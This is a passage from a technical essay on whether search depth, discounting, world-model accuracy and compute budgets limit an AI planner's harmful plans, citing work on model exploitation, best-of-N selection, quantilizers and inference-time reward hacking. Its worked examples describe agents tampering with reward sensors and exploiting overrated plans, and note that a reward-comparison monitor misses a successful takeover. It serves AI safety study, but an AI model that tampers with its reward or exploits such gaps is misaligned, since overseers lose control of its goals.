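The trusted policy doesn't protect the agent completely. Efroni and colleagues proved that a planner using a policy's values earns at least as much reward as that policy from every state, and more from at least one state unless the policy is already optimal. The theorem concerns the reward as written, so the planner will depart from the trusted behaviour if it can find a higher-scoring exploit within its search depth.

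The trusted policy also has to make almost no mistakes. Suppose it tampers by accident once every 200 steps on average. It will then sometimes end up in state 5 and collect the large readings, which raises its value to 103 in state 0 and 110 in state 1. A planner that simulates one step now scores tampering at 109 and working at 103, so it tampers in state 0. Even one accident every 400 steps is enough. The policy has no preference for tampering, but its values are higher in states closer to the sensor.

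Designers can avoid this by leaving accidents out of the calculation or by adding a fixed horizon. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) uses values that combine both restrictions, counting the rewards a fixed policy earns over h steps. If h is 10 and there is one accident every 200 steps, the policy almost never reaches state 5 from state 1 within those 10 steps, so the one-step planner goes back to working in state 0.

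Hamze and colleagues obtained values of this combined kind by simulating a driving rule for 10 or 20 further steps. With one simulated step before the rule took over, collisions remained common. With two, the 10-step version had no collisions, but the 20-step version still had them in 3 per cent of runs. The researchers attribute the worse result to the rule, which did not capture how the surrounding traffic would behave. Following it for longer added more errors than useful information.

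### Values learned under a low discount factor

Designers can also train the value function with a low discount factor γ. In the tampering environment at a γ of 0.6, working forever is worth 2.5, while tampering from state 0 is worth 1.94. The agent works in state 0, and further training won't change this because these are the optimal values for that discount factor. But raising the sensor reading from 10 to 13 is enough to make tampering worth more than working, and an agent in state 1 will tamper even at a reading of 10.

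The planner has to use the same discount factor as the value function. Suppose the designers train the values at 0.6 but leave the planner at 0.99. State 2 has a value of 5.4, because an agent there would tamper even at a γ of 0.6. A planner in state 0 that simulates two steps scores two "tamper" actions at 0.99² × 5.4 = 5.3 and two "work" actions at 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² × 2.5 = 4.4. It therefore tampers, although an agent using 0.6 throughout would choose "work". Hamze and colleagues warn about this mismatch as a source of inaccuracy, but it can also remove a safety margin.

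### Values supplied by an overseer

The agent can also rely on a person to judge the distant future by rating how promising each action or state is, which is in effect what an approval reward does. Farquhar and colleagues describe one-step optimisation as preventing the learning algorithm from carrying future rewards back to earlier actions, so any foresight has to come from the ratings. This arrangement prevents the growth shown in the table as long as the overseer doesn't base the ratings on the results of earlier tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that it burdens the user, who has to work out which actions deserve credit for later results and is also responsible for avoiding long-term harm.

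### Which limits survive bootstrapping

| Limit | Effect once the planner uses long-term learned values |
|---|---|
| Search depth | Doesn't limit how distant the agent's goals can be |
| Compute budget | Doesn't limit how distant the agent's goals can be |
| Hard cutoff on simulated rewards only | Fails, because the terminal value adds later rewards |
| Hard cutoff that also applies to the values | Holds at D + h steps |
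| Trusted-policy values, never refitted | Limit deliberate schemes to the search depth, if the policy makes almost no mistakes |
| Low discount factor, used throughout | Holds for prizes below a certain size |
| Terminal constraint | Holds, if the safe set and world model are correct |

The terminal constraint survives because it excludes plans regardless of their scores, so a high terminal value cannot bring them back.

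A cutoff also has to be in place during training. Setting the terminal value to zero afterwards would make TD-MPC2 a three-step planner but would not affect Dreamer, whose policy network has already learned from long-term values. Someone checking an agent therefore can't rely on the search depth in its settings file and would need to find out which rewards its developers used to train the value function and the policy, how far into the future those rewards extended, and whether later training changed them.

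## When a shorter horizon protects against errors in the world model

Most of the worked examples so far have assumed a correct world model, so any exploit the planner found would really have earned the reward. A learned world model makes mistakes, so the planner can also choose a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong. This is called model exploitation. Engineers often keep horizons short for this reason, and there is fairly good evidence that it helps, though it doesn't protect against faults in the reward.

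### How a planner finds its model's mistakes

Suppose the designers of the tampering environment seal the sensor, so that "tamper" has no effect in state 4 and the agent stays there. The world model, learned from older data, still predicts that the action leads to state 5, where the sensor reads 10 on every step. With a terminal value of zero and a cutoff of 6 steps, a planner in state 0 expects 10 from tampering and 6 from working. It tampers until it reaches state 4, then keeps trying to break the seal, earning nothing, until new data corrects the model. With a cutoff of 5 steps, it expects nothing from tampering and keeps working.

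Longer simulations go wrong more often because the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, a 10-step simulation has a 90 per cent chance of being right throughout, but a 100-step simulation has a 37 per cent chance.

Search makes the problem worse because it tends to select plans that the model scores too highly. Suppose all plans are worth the same, and the model's scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent has two actions to choose from at each step, there are 8 three-step plans, and the highest score among them is too high by 1.4 on average. This average error rises to 3.2 for the highest-scoring of the 1,024 ten-step plans, and to 4.9 for the highest-scoring of the roughly one million twenty-step plans. Real errors don't fit these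 assumptions exactly, because longer plans tend to have larger errors and plans that begin with the same steps share some of their errors.

### Why restricting the policies does not rule it out

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation by comparing how the real environment and the world model rank policies. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) its expected discounted reward in the world model. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

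J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

With the sealed sensor and a discount factor γ of 0.9, always working is worth 10 in both the model and reality. Always tampering is worth 59 in the model and 0 in reality, so the model reverses the order of these two policies.

A model can be exploitable in this sense without misleading the planner. At a γ of 0.6, the model assigns a value of 1.94 to constant tampering and 0.32 to a policy that tampers four times and then works. In reality the second policy is better, since constant tampering earns nothing. This error does no harm because the model assigns constant working a higher value than either, so the planner works.

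The main theorem shows that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the set of policies contains an "open" subset, in which every sufficiently small change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the subset. An imperfect model then always reverses the order of some pair of policies, unless the ranking of all the policies is the same in the model as in reality, or all the policies have equal value in one of them.

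The proof compares how J and Ĵ change as the policy changes. If a small change to some policy raises one and lowers the other, the model ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. If no such change exists anywhere in the open subset, J and Ĵ rise and fall together there. Both are ratios of polynomials, so this agreement extends to all the other policies, and the model ranks every pair correctly.

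Keeping only good policies does not help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best. It also covers the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. For a finite list of policies, the researchers know of no simple conditions that guarantee that a safe but imperfect model exists. The clearest exception is when γ is 0, because predictions about the next state then cannot affect the ranking.

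### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the researchers also define a weaker standard. A model is ε-exploitable if some policy π has a value more than ε higher than another policy π′ in reality, but more than ε lower in the model. They prove that a short enough effective horizon rules this out.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. It measures the model's error by δ, the largest difference between the predicted and real probability of any event at the next step, taken over every state and action. The safe horizon is

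H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

and the model is not ε-exploitable, on any set of policies, if the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most H. When ε is 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ.

| Largest model error δ | H if ε = 0.1 | H if ε = 1 | H if ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 steps | 4.2 steps | 16 steps |
| 0.01 | 3.7 steps | 11 steps | 37 steps |
| 0.0001 | 32 steps | 101 steps | 322 steps |

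With ε at 1, extending the horizon from 11 steps to 101 requires a model a hundred times as accurate. A γ of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, would require a δ of about 1 in 9,800. The γ of 0.997 that MuZero uses in Atari games would require a δ of about 1 in 110,000.

The proof is short. Write h for the effective horizon.

1. For any policy, the model's estimate of its value is wrong by at most B = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ). The worst case is an environment that pays 1 per step until the agent falls into a state that pays nothing, where the model and reality differ by δ on the chance of falling at each step.
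2. Suppose the model is ε-exploitable. It turns a gap of more than ε into a gap of more than ε the other way, so its errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε.
3. Neither error can exceed B, so B must be greater than ε.
4. If B is at most ε, the model is therefore not ε-exploitable. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon.

When δ is 0.01 and h is 11, B is 11 − 11/1.1, or 1. Raising h to 100 with the same model raises B to about 50, half of all the reward the agent could earn. The researchers also show that any longer horizon would be unsafe in some environment. In their example, one action is safe, another leads to a worthless state with probability δ, and the model does not distinguish the two.

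A longer horizon requires a much more accurate model partly because ε is held fixed. A policy's total reward is at most h, so a fixed ε becomes a smaller share of that maximum as the horizon grows. If designers instead tolerated errors of up to a tenth of h, the same bound would allow an h of 1 + 1/(9δ), and a tenfold horizon would need only about ten times the accuracy. A fixed ε seems more suitable for safety, since a given amount of damage is no more acceptable when the horizon is longer.

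The theorem is about discounting, but similar reasoning works for a hard cutoff of N steps. After k steps, the real and predicted probabilities of any event differ by at most 1 − (1−δ)ᵏ. Over N rewards, these differences add up to a total error of at most roughly δN²/2. To keep this bound to 1 or less, N can be at most 14 if δ is 0.01, and 142 if δ is 0.0001.

Safety can also require a minimum horizon. The car that must look 40 steps ahead to be sure of stopping would meet the same standard only if δ were about 0.0013 or less. Its model may not be that accurate, and then no horizon would be both long enough to avoid collisions and short enough to keep the prediction errors within the limit.

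### What the theorem requires designers to know

Because δ is the largest error over all states and actions, the guarantee may be useless for a model that is accurate on average. In the tampering environment with the sealed sensor, the model is right about eleven of the twelve state-action pairs but completely wrong about the other, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon is only 1 + ε steps.

Measuring δ would take a lot of data. If a model predicts a single outcome for an action in a given state and is right 300 times in a row, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate for that action in that state is below 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 correct predictions in a row. In an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, testing every action in every state to that standard would take about 300 million trials,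 and the tester would have to try the dangerous actions too.

The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that can observe the state it is in. Robots that move continuously and rely on camera images meet neither condition. For them, the formula is still a guide to how horizon and accuracy trade off, but its guarantee does not apply.

### Short horizons and overfitting

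Long before this theorem, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues gave another explanation of why a short horizon can help when the model comes from limited data. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, they compare planning to fitting a curve through noisy measurements. A curve with many adjustable parts can follow the noise as well as the pattern, which is called overfitting. They prove that lengthening the planning horizon has a similar effect to adding adjustable parts, because it makes the class of policies available to the planner more complex. Their bound predicts that a shorter horizon can reduce overfitting and give a policy that performs better in reality, and their experiments confirmed this.

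In the tampering environment, a shorter horizon reduces the number of policies that could be optimal. If γ is below 0.1, working is best in each of states 0 to 4 whatever the model predicts about the next state, because even an immediate jump to state 5 would not be worth the lost reward. Bad data about where actions lead therefore cannot change the plan. If γ is above 0.1, either action could be best in each of those five states, depending on the model, so there are 32 possible policies and errors in the data can lead the agent to choose the wrong one.

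The safe-horizon theorem omits the loss from ignoring later rewards, because it evaluates policies with the planner's own discount factor. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) includes this loss by comparing the agent's policy with the one that is best at every sufficiently high discount factor. The paper splits the shortfall in long-run reward into two parts. The bias is what the agent would lose by discounting heavily even with a perfect model. The variance is the further loss from planning in an approximate model, and it shrinks as data accumulates. A short horizon improves long-run performance only if it reduces the variance by more than it increases the bias.

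Lefebvre and Durand's bound on the bias is small when the agent's choice of action has little effect on which state comes next. For example, if a recommender system's suggestions do not influence later outcomes, its designers can treat each recommendation as a separate one-step problem. Partial observability, where the agent cannot see the full state, can also reduce the bias, because different situations look the same to the agent and its actions appear to have less influence. They conclude that a short horizon may be especially useful in this case, although they describe part of the bound as quite loose.

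Bias can be misleading for safety because it can include reward that the designers want the agent to forgo. In the original tampering environment, with long-run reward scored at γ = 0.99, an agent in state 0 that always works earns 851 less than one that tampers, and this difference counts as bias. A developer who tunes the discount factor to minimise the total shortfall will therefore tend to choose one high enough to make the agent tamper once the data is good enough to support it.

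### Experiments with learned models

*HaM-World* tested how many steps a planner with a learned model should simulate. The paper trained the planner to control four simulated machines with six-step plans, then froze the learned weights and varied only the search depth. It measured prediction error by comparing the model's internal descriptions of the simulated state and of the state the machine actually reached.

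| Task | Error after 3 steps | Error after 20 steps | Score at depth 6 | Best depth and score | Score at depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 0.77 | 7.30 | 58.9 | 12 steps, 63.6 | 61.7 (up 4.8%) |
| Run on two legs | 1.21 | 9.45 | 184.4 | 14 steps, 196.2 | 168.1 (down 8.8%) |
| Move an arm to a target | 1.28 | 14.05 | 150.6 | 6 steps, 150.6 | 126.0 (down 16.3%) |
| Spin an object with a finger | 0.72 | 11.55 | 254.0 | 6 steps, 254.0 | 36.0 (down 85.8%) |

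The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. Planning 20 steps ahead also took more than three times as long. The two tasks with the largest errors after 20 steps lost the most, but the finger task lost far more than the arm task even though its error was smaller. So the size of the prediction error alone doesn't show how much harm it will do.

The experiment varied the search depth but not the planning horizon. Every plan ended with a learned terminal value, and γ was 0.99 throughout, so rewards 100 steps away mattered about as much at depth 6 as at depth 20. Deeper search replaced part of the value estimate with simulated steps, and on three tasks the 20-step simulation led to worse choices. The results support limiting search depth for accuracy, but they don't show that an agent does better by discounting future rewards more heavily.

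Bad predictions may not be the only cause. The planner drew the same number of candidate plans at every depth, so it searched longer plans less thoroughly. A 20-step plan has more than three times as many actions to choose as a six-step one. The model was trained on sequences of only eight steps. Repeating the test with the simulator as the world model would separate the effects of poor search and poor prediction.

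A further test measured how well the two systems ranked plans. In each of 600 starting situations, the researchers gave both systems the same 64 candidate plans, then ran the plans in the simulator to find their real order. *HaM-World* picked the best plan in 33 per cent of cases and TD-MPC2 in 15 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent for a random choice. The correlation between predicted and real rankings was 0.42 for *HaM-World* and 0.26 for TD-MPC2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both systems therefore often ranked a worse plan above a better one, even when the plans were short. By choosing the wrong plan, *HaM-World* lost 0.33 in reward on average and TD-MPC2 lost 0.67.

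In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) describe a planner that starts with five plans from a learned policy and adjusts their actions in whatever direction raises the predicted score. They varied its settings on three simulated control tasks. Simulating more steps made performance worse on some tasks, and so did more rounds of adjustment. They suggest that an inaccurate model may be the reason, especially when the planner simulates more steps than the model did in training. If they are right, limiting the horizon is only a partial remedy, because a more thorough search over the same number of steps can also find plans that the model overrates.

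They also tried penalising uncertainty. The planner lowers a plan's score where the system's learned value functions disagree, which is a sign that the plan relies on unfamiliar states. Removing the penalty reduced the score on a humanoid reaching task from 4,348 to 4,239, but increased the success rate on a button-pressing task from 67 to 100 per cent. Adding the penalty to TD-MPC2 reduced performance in all three groups of tasks.

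A short search can also make the planner more dependent on errors in the terminal value. Spieler and Behnke cite earlier evidence that TD-MPC2 overestimates values. With a discount factor of 0.99, the terminal value is weighted by 0.97 after three steps and 0.82 after twenty, so a three-step planner includes almost all of any overestimate.

A value function trained on simulated experience may reproduce the model's mistakes. In the environment with the sealed sensor, values learned entirely inside the wrong model are the same as they would be if the sensor were still reachable. With γ at 0.99, even a planner that simulates a single step heads towards a sensor it can never control. To prevent this, designers have to shorten the horizon of the values as well as the search depth, or learn the values from real experience.

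### Wrong predictions and wrong rewards

An agent may tamper because either its world model or its reward is wrong. Its first actions are the same in both cases, but the remedies differ.

| | Sealed sensor, wrong model | Reachable sensor, wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the agent expects after the takeover | 10 per step | 10 per step |
| Reward it receives | 0 | 10 per step |
| Effect of correcting the model | The agent stops tampering | None, because the model is already correct |
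| Longest safe cutoff from state 0 | 5 steps until someone corrects the model, then any length | 5 steps, however good the model is |

A monitor that compares predicted with actual reward would detect the failure at the sealed sensor but not the successful takeover, because in the takeover the agent receives exactly the reward it predicted. The planner in the Camera Dropbox experiment had a correct model and still blocked the camera once its horizon was long enough.

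*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows formally that for any model that reverses the ranking of two policies, there is a wrong reward function that would reverse the same ranking in the real environment. The converse is false. Suppose the designers want an agent to press button A, but the agent is rewarded for pressing button B and nothing else affects the reward. The agent will press B whatever its model predicts and however short its horizon is.

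The safe horizon therefore gives no protection against a wrong reward, and it grows without limit as the model improves. In the original tampering environment, the agent starts to tamper at an effective horizon of about 2.7 steps. If its designers set the horizon by the theorem and tolerate reversals worth up to 1, the reward for one step of work, the theorem permits that horizon once δ falls below about 0.022. The agent can then begin tampering after an upgrade that only made its predictions more accurate. A developer who shortened the horizon because of a poor model can safely lengthen it when the model improves only if the old limit was not also preventing harm from a flawed reward.

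## What a compute budget does and does not bound

A smaller compute budget gives a planner fewer chances to find a harmful plan. If the planner draws its candidate plans independently from a fixed source, this gives an exact guarantee that holds even if both the reward and the world model are wrong. The guarantee fails for planners that use the results of one simulation to choose the next, as MuZero and TD-MPC2 do.

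### The best of N plans

Suppose a planner draws N complete plans from a trusted source, such as a model that imitates careful human operators, and carries out the one with the highest score. Let p be the chance that a single draw is catastrophic. The planner can only choose a plan it has drawn, so the chance that it chooses a catastrophic one is no greater than the chance that at least one of the N draws is catastrophic, which is at most Np. If p is one in a million and N is 1,000, this limit is 0.1 per cent.

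The argument does not depend on how plans are scored, so it holds even if the reward ranks every catastrophic plan at the top. It also holds whether the harm arrives a second later or ten years later.

Developers of language models call this method best-of-N sampling. The model writes N answers to a question, and a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate each answer, picks one. By the same reasoning, selection makes no possible answer or plan more than N times as likely as it was under the source, so the average harm is at most N times the source's average.

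Jessica Taylor designed an agent around this kind of limit while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Her "quantilizer" ranks the source's actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost is at most 10 times that of following the source when the agent chooses from the top 10 per cent, and at most 100 times when it chooses from the top 1 per cent. A quantilizer that uses the top 0.1 per cent has the same worst-case factor as picking the best of 1,000 plans, but its average choice ranks above 99.95 per cent of the source's plans, compared with 99.90 per cent for the best of 1,000. MIRI also says that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way.

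An agent that settles for "good enough" might still build a second agent that maximises without restraint, since that is an effective way to reach almost any target. A quantilizer would rarely do this if the source it draws actions from rarely does. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in situations where the source's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

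### Measuring how far selection moves the planner

Researchers often measure the effect of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each plan, they take the logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability under the source, and they average this over the selected plans. For the best of N, if there are so many possible plans that two draws never tie, the result is

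log N − (N−1)/N

To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of the source's plans that score below the chosen one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of N it has density N·uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log N + (N−1) log u over the best-of-N distribution, where log u averages −1/N. If draws can tie, for example because the same plan can come up twice, the formula is only an upper bound.

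The formula gives a KL divergence of 5.9 for N = 1,000 and only 12.8 for N = 1,000,000. This slow growth can be misleading, because the KL divergence limits only an average, and a selection rule can stay within that limit while making one rare plan very common. Another rule with a KL divergence of 5.9 could choose a one-in-a-million plan 48 per cent of the time, whereas the best of 1,000 chooses it at most 0.1 per cent of the time. The safety guarantee comes from the limit on each separate plan, whose probability can rise at most N-fold.

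### What the guarantee requires

Designers need a good estimate of p. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in a million, testers would need about three million draws with no catastrophic plan. They would also have to recognise such a plan without carrying it out.

The bound covers a single decision. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

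Choosing one action at a time can be far more dangerous than choosing among whole plans. In the six-state tampering environment, suppose the source tampers by accident once every 200 steps. The probability of five "tamper" actions in a row is then one in 320 billion, so a planner that picks the best of 1,000 five-step plans has at most a one in 320 million chance of choosing that sequence. Now suppose the planner has a learned value function that favours tampering, and splits the same 1,000 draws across five decisions, picking the best of 200 single actions each time. Each set of 200 has a 63 per cent chance of containing "tamper", so the planner takes control of the sensor within five steps about 10 per cent of the time.

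A language model can also generate text in blocks, choosing the best of n continuations for each one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the resulting KL divergence is at most the average number of blocks times an estimate of the divergence from a single selection.

A small compute budget can still be useful if the policy that proposes actions is good. Alrasheed and colleagues had a robot's policy propose eight actions and used a world model to choose among them, which raised the success rate on 16 tasks from 65 to 77 per cent. At any one decision, choosing among eight proposals can make a particular mistake at most eight times as likely as it would be under the policy alone.

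If the source produces a useful plan only once in 1,000 draws, however, the planner needs an N of about 1,000 to find one, and it will find equally rare exploits just as often. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the source produces catastrophic plans much less often than good ones.

### When more candidates give worse results

The N-fold limit is useful against rare catastrophes, but it does little to bound ordinary mistakes. As with errors in a world model, a larger search is more likely to pick a plan that the score overrates, so choices can get worse as N grows.

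Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare best-of-N with a better policy that the designers would like to match. They show that for large enough N, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant multiple of

R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √N·ε

Here R is the maximum reward and ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the source's answers. The coverage coefficient, C, measures how much more often the better policy gives its answers than the source does. If good answers make up 1 per cent of the source's output and the better policy gives only those, in the same relative proportions as the source, C is 100.

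As N grows, the planner is more likely to have drawn a good answer, which shrinks the C term, but also more likely to have drawn one that the reward model badly overrates, which increases the √N term. With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and with the constants and the logarithm left out, the sum is smallest at N = 159, at about 0.19, and rises to 0.91 at N = 8,192. These figures are upper bounds, but Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the shortfall does grow roughly in proportion to √N.

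They tested this with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, choosing among 8,192 answers to each question. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking a single answer.

| Reward model and size | School maths | University-style maths and chemistry | Advanced maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
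| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

With the weakest reward model, 8,192 attempts at a school maths question gave worse answers than one attempt. With the other three reward models, the large budget gave better answers than one attempt, though the largest was not always the best. The maths and chemistry results are the least certain, with margins of error of about 6 points either way.

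In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses, in a setting where they knew every response's true quality. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the score accurate except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. As n increased, the true quality of the selected response rose and then fell. Even when only the top 5 per cent of scores were misleading, a rule that sometimes passes over the highest score achieved about 10 per cent higher true quality than best-of-n from n = 50 upwards.

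They also state a theorem that true reward under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. If this were always so, a developer could raise n until quality began to fall and know that the best setting had just gone by. But the theorem, which covers any bounded true reward, appears to be too broad. Suppose a plan is good if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and bad otherwise. The chance of choosing a good plan is then

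0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63 per cent at n = 3, 27 per cent at n = 26, 70 per cent at n = 250 and under 1 per cent at n = 5,000. The theorem's conclusion does hold if quality turns at most once as the score rises. Without that assumption, tests at small budgets cannot show what will happen at larger ones.

### Separating the limit from the budget

Huang and colleagues propose a method that does not deteriorate in this way. It accepts an answer with a probability that depends on how far the answer's score exceeds a threshold. The designers set a limit on how much more likely the method can make any answer, and drawing more candidates doesn't raise that limit. On the school maths questions with the weakest reward model, the method turned the 5.6 per cent loss into a 0.9 per cent gain, which is within the margin of error of zero.

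In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) partly defend ordinary best-of-N. They measure quality by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is better than a fresh one from the source. By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and they attribute the shortcomings found in the earlier paper, which Block also worked on, to that paper's assumptions. They agree that a large N still leads to reward hacking. They propose a variant that penalises making answers much more likely than they were under the source, and prove that its performance does not decline as N grows.

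Like a quantilizer, both remedies let the designers control how strongly selection can favour an answer separately from how many answers the planner draws. For safety, the strength of selection is a better quantity to fix than the compute budget. It also stays the same if computing becomes cheaper and the developers draw more answers.

### Heavy-tailed errors

How much a planner gains from a larger budget depends on how often the score is extremely wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score U as the sum of a plan's true value V and an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, so extremely large values are not especially rare. If V and X are independent and only X is heavy-tailed, then as the required score rises, the average true value of the plans that reach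 it approaches the average for all plans the planner samples from. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average true value instead rises without limit.

For example, let true value be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors in estimating it have the same distribution, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has a true value 2.3 above average. If an error instead exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, the largest of 1,000 errors is typically about 38. That is much larger than any difference in true value, so the chosen plan is less than 0.1 better than average.

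The N-fold guarantee still holds in this case, because it does not depend on the score. But the planner accepts up to 1,000 times the source's risk for almost no benefit.

A penalty on KL divergence does not solve the problem. With the same heavy-tailed errors, a policy can raise the probability of an error above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵. This adds at least 10 to the average score at a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. If the chance of an error exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, raising the probability of an error above one million to 10⁻⁵ would produce a KL divergence of about 10. Capping the reward, as Holtman proposes, prevents this particular failure.

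Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models. Starling 7B's scores looked light-tailed for 16,000 passages written by a language model but were ambiguous for random strings. A sample of that size gives little information about passages rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched for strings with exceptionally high scores. A model that produced the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. They conclude that these rewards are probably light-tailed, but warn that true value and error are probably not independent in practice and that future rewards may have heavier tails.

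Heavy tails in the harm itself would be worse. The guarantee limits average harm to N times the source's average harm, which is not a useful limit if rare disasters make the source's average enormous.

### Planners that learn from earlier candidates

Alrasheed and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to control a robot arm. The method draws a batch of plans, keeps those with the highest scores, fits a new distribution to them, and draws the next batch from that distribution.

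Suppose a planner evaluates 1,000 plans in five batches of 200, and after each of the first four batches it refits its sampling distribution to the top-scoring tenth. One plan in a million is catastrophic under the original distribution, and these plans score higher than all others. In an idealised case, each refit reproduces the top tenth of the previous distribution exactly. The catastrophic plans are all in that top tenth, so each refit makes them ten times as common. By the last batch they make up 1 per cent of the distribution, and the chance that at least one of the 200 plans is catastrophic is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If the planner had drawn all 1,000 plans from the original distribution, the chance would have been 0.1 per cent.

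In this idealised case, the last batch is equivalent to two million independent draws. TD-MPC2 draws 512 candidates per round and refits its sampling distribution to the best 64. If those refits were also exact, the last of its six rounds would be equivalent to nearly 17 million draws from the first round's distribution, although TD-MPC2 evaluates only about 3,000 plans in total.

Real refits are inexact because twenty surviving plans give little information about a catastrophic plan that the planner has not yet drawn, and most planners fit a simple bell curve. To see how much this matters, suppose each plan is a single number, initially drawn from a standard normal distribution. Higher numbers score higher, and numbers above 4.75 are catastrophic, which again makes one plan in a million catastrophic initially. The table gives the chance that each batch of 200 contains a catastrophic plan,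 ignoring random variation in where the top tenth falls.

| Batch | Exact refit | Bell curve, mean and spread refitted | Bell curve, only the mean refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.2% | almost 0 | 24% |
| 3 | 2% | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 4 | 18% | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 5 | 87% | almost 0 | almost 100% |

If the planner refits both the mean and the spread, the curve narrows so quickly that the search stalls near 3 and never reaches the catastrophic region, which makes it safer than 1,000 independent draws. If the planner keeps the original spread, it is almost certain to reach the region by the third batch. All three planners have the same compute budget, so one cannot tell from the budget alone which of them is safe. Engineers also have a practical reason to keep some spread, because a search that narrows too early misses good plans.

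### Gradients and trees

Gradient-based planners, such as *Dream-MPC*, adjust a plan in the direction that raises its predicted score. Suppose a plan has 20 settings between 0 and 1 and is catastrophic if all of them are above 0.5. Choosing each setting at random produces such a plan about once in a million draws. But if the predicted score rises with every setting, the planner needs only a single gradient calculation to determine that increasing all 20 will raise the score. If each adjustment increases every setting by 0.1, the planner reaches a catastrophic plan within six adjustments from any starting point.

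Tree search can use the same structure. If a high setting always raises the value estimate, the planner can choose the settings one at a time, comparing a high and a low value for each, which takes 40 evaluations.

Both methods depend on signs of progress. If the score stays flat until all 20 settings are high, the gradient is zero and the tree search has no basis for choosing one branch over another. The planner then needs about as many attempts as random sampling would. Designers usually try to provide signs of progress, through a more informative reward or a learned value function, because they help the planner find good plans. The same changes can let the planner find far more within a fixed budget, including exploits.

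### What counts as one budget

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) gives several reasons why limiting computation at the time of use would not be enough to control advanced agents. Researchers know much less about how performance grows with this kind of computation than with training. The relationship also depends on the search method, the model and the difficulty of the task.

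Many copies of an agent can also search at once, perhaps run by companies that do not know of one another. Osogami points out that because Monte Carlo tree search is partly random, more copies mean a greater chance that one of them finds a loophole. In the simpler case of best-of-N sampling, suppose that one plan in a million is catastrophic and that the score favours such plans. If 1,000 copies each draw 1,000 plans, they draw a million in total, and the chance that at least one copy chooses a catastrophic plan is 63 per cent, even though the chance for any single copy is below 0.1 per cent.

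An agent can also reuse results from an earlier search, or retrieve information that another agent used a lot of computation to produce. TD-MPC2 reuses results on a small scale when it starts each decision from the previous solution. A limit per decision then leaves out most of the computation that went into the choice. Designers could instead limit the total computation for a whole task, across all the copies working on it, but they would have to track what the agents save and share.

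### Training in place of search

Training can also replace search, as it did for the agent that Dunbar and colleagues trained. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a given amount of training can replace in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a forerunner of MuZero, and saved copies at various stages of training. He then tested some of the copies on a nine-by-nine board with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

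Each tenfold increase in training compute let the agent play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search, down to a tree with a single node. At that rate, an agent limited to 1 node instead of 512 could recover its strength with about 200 times as much training compute. This result is from 2021, and the game is small enough that Jones trained a perfect player in under three hours on one graphics card. The ratio may be quite different for other tasks.

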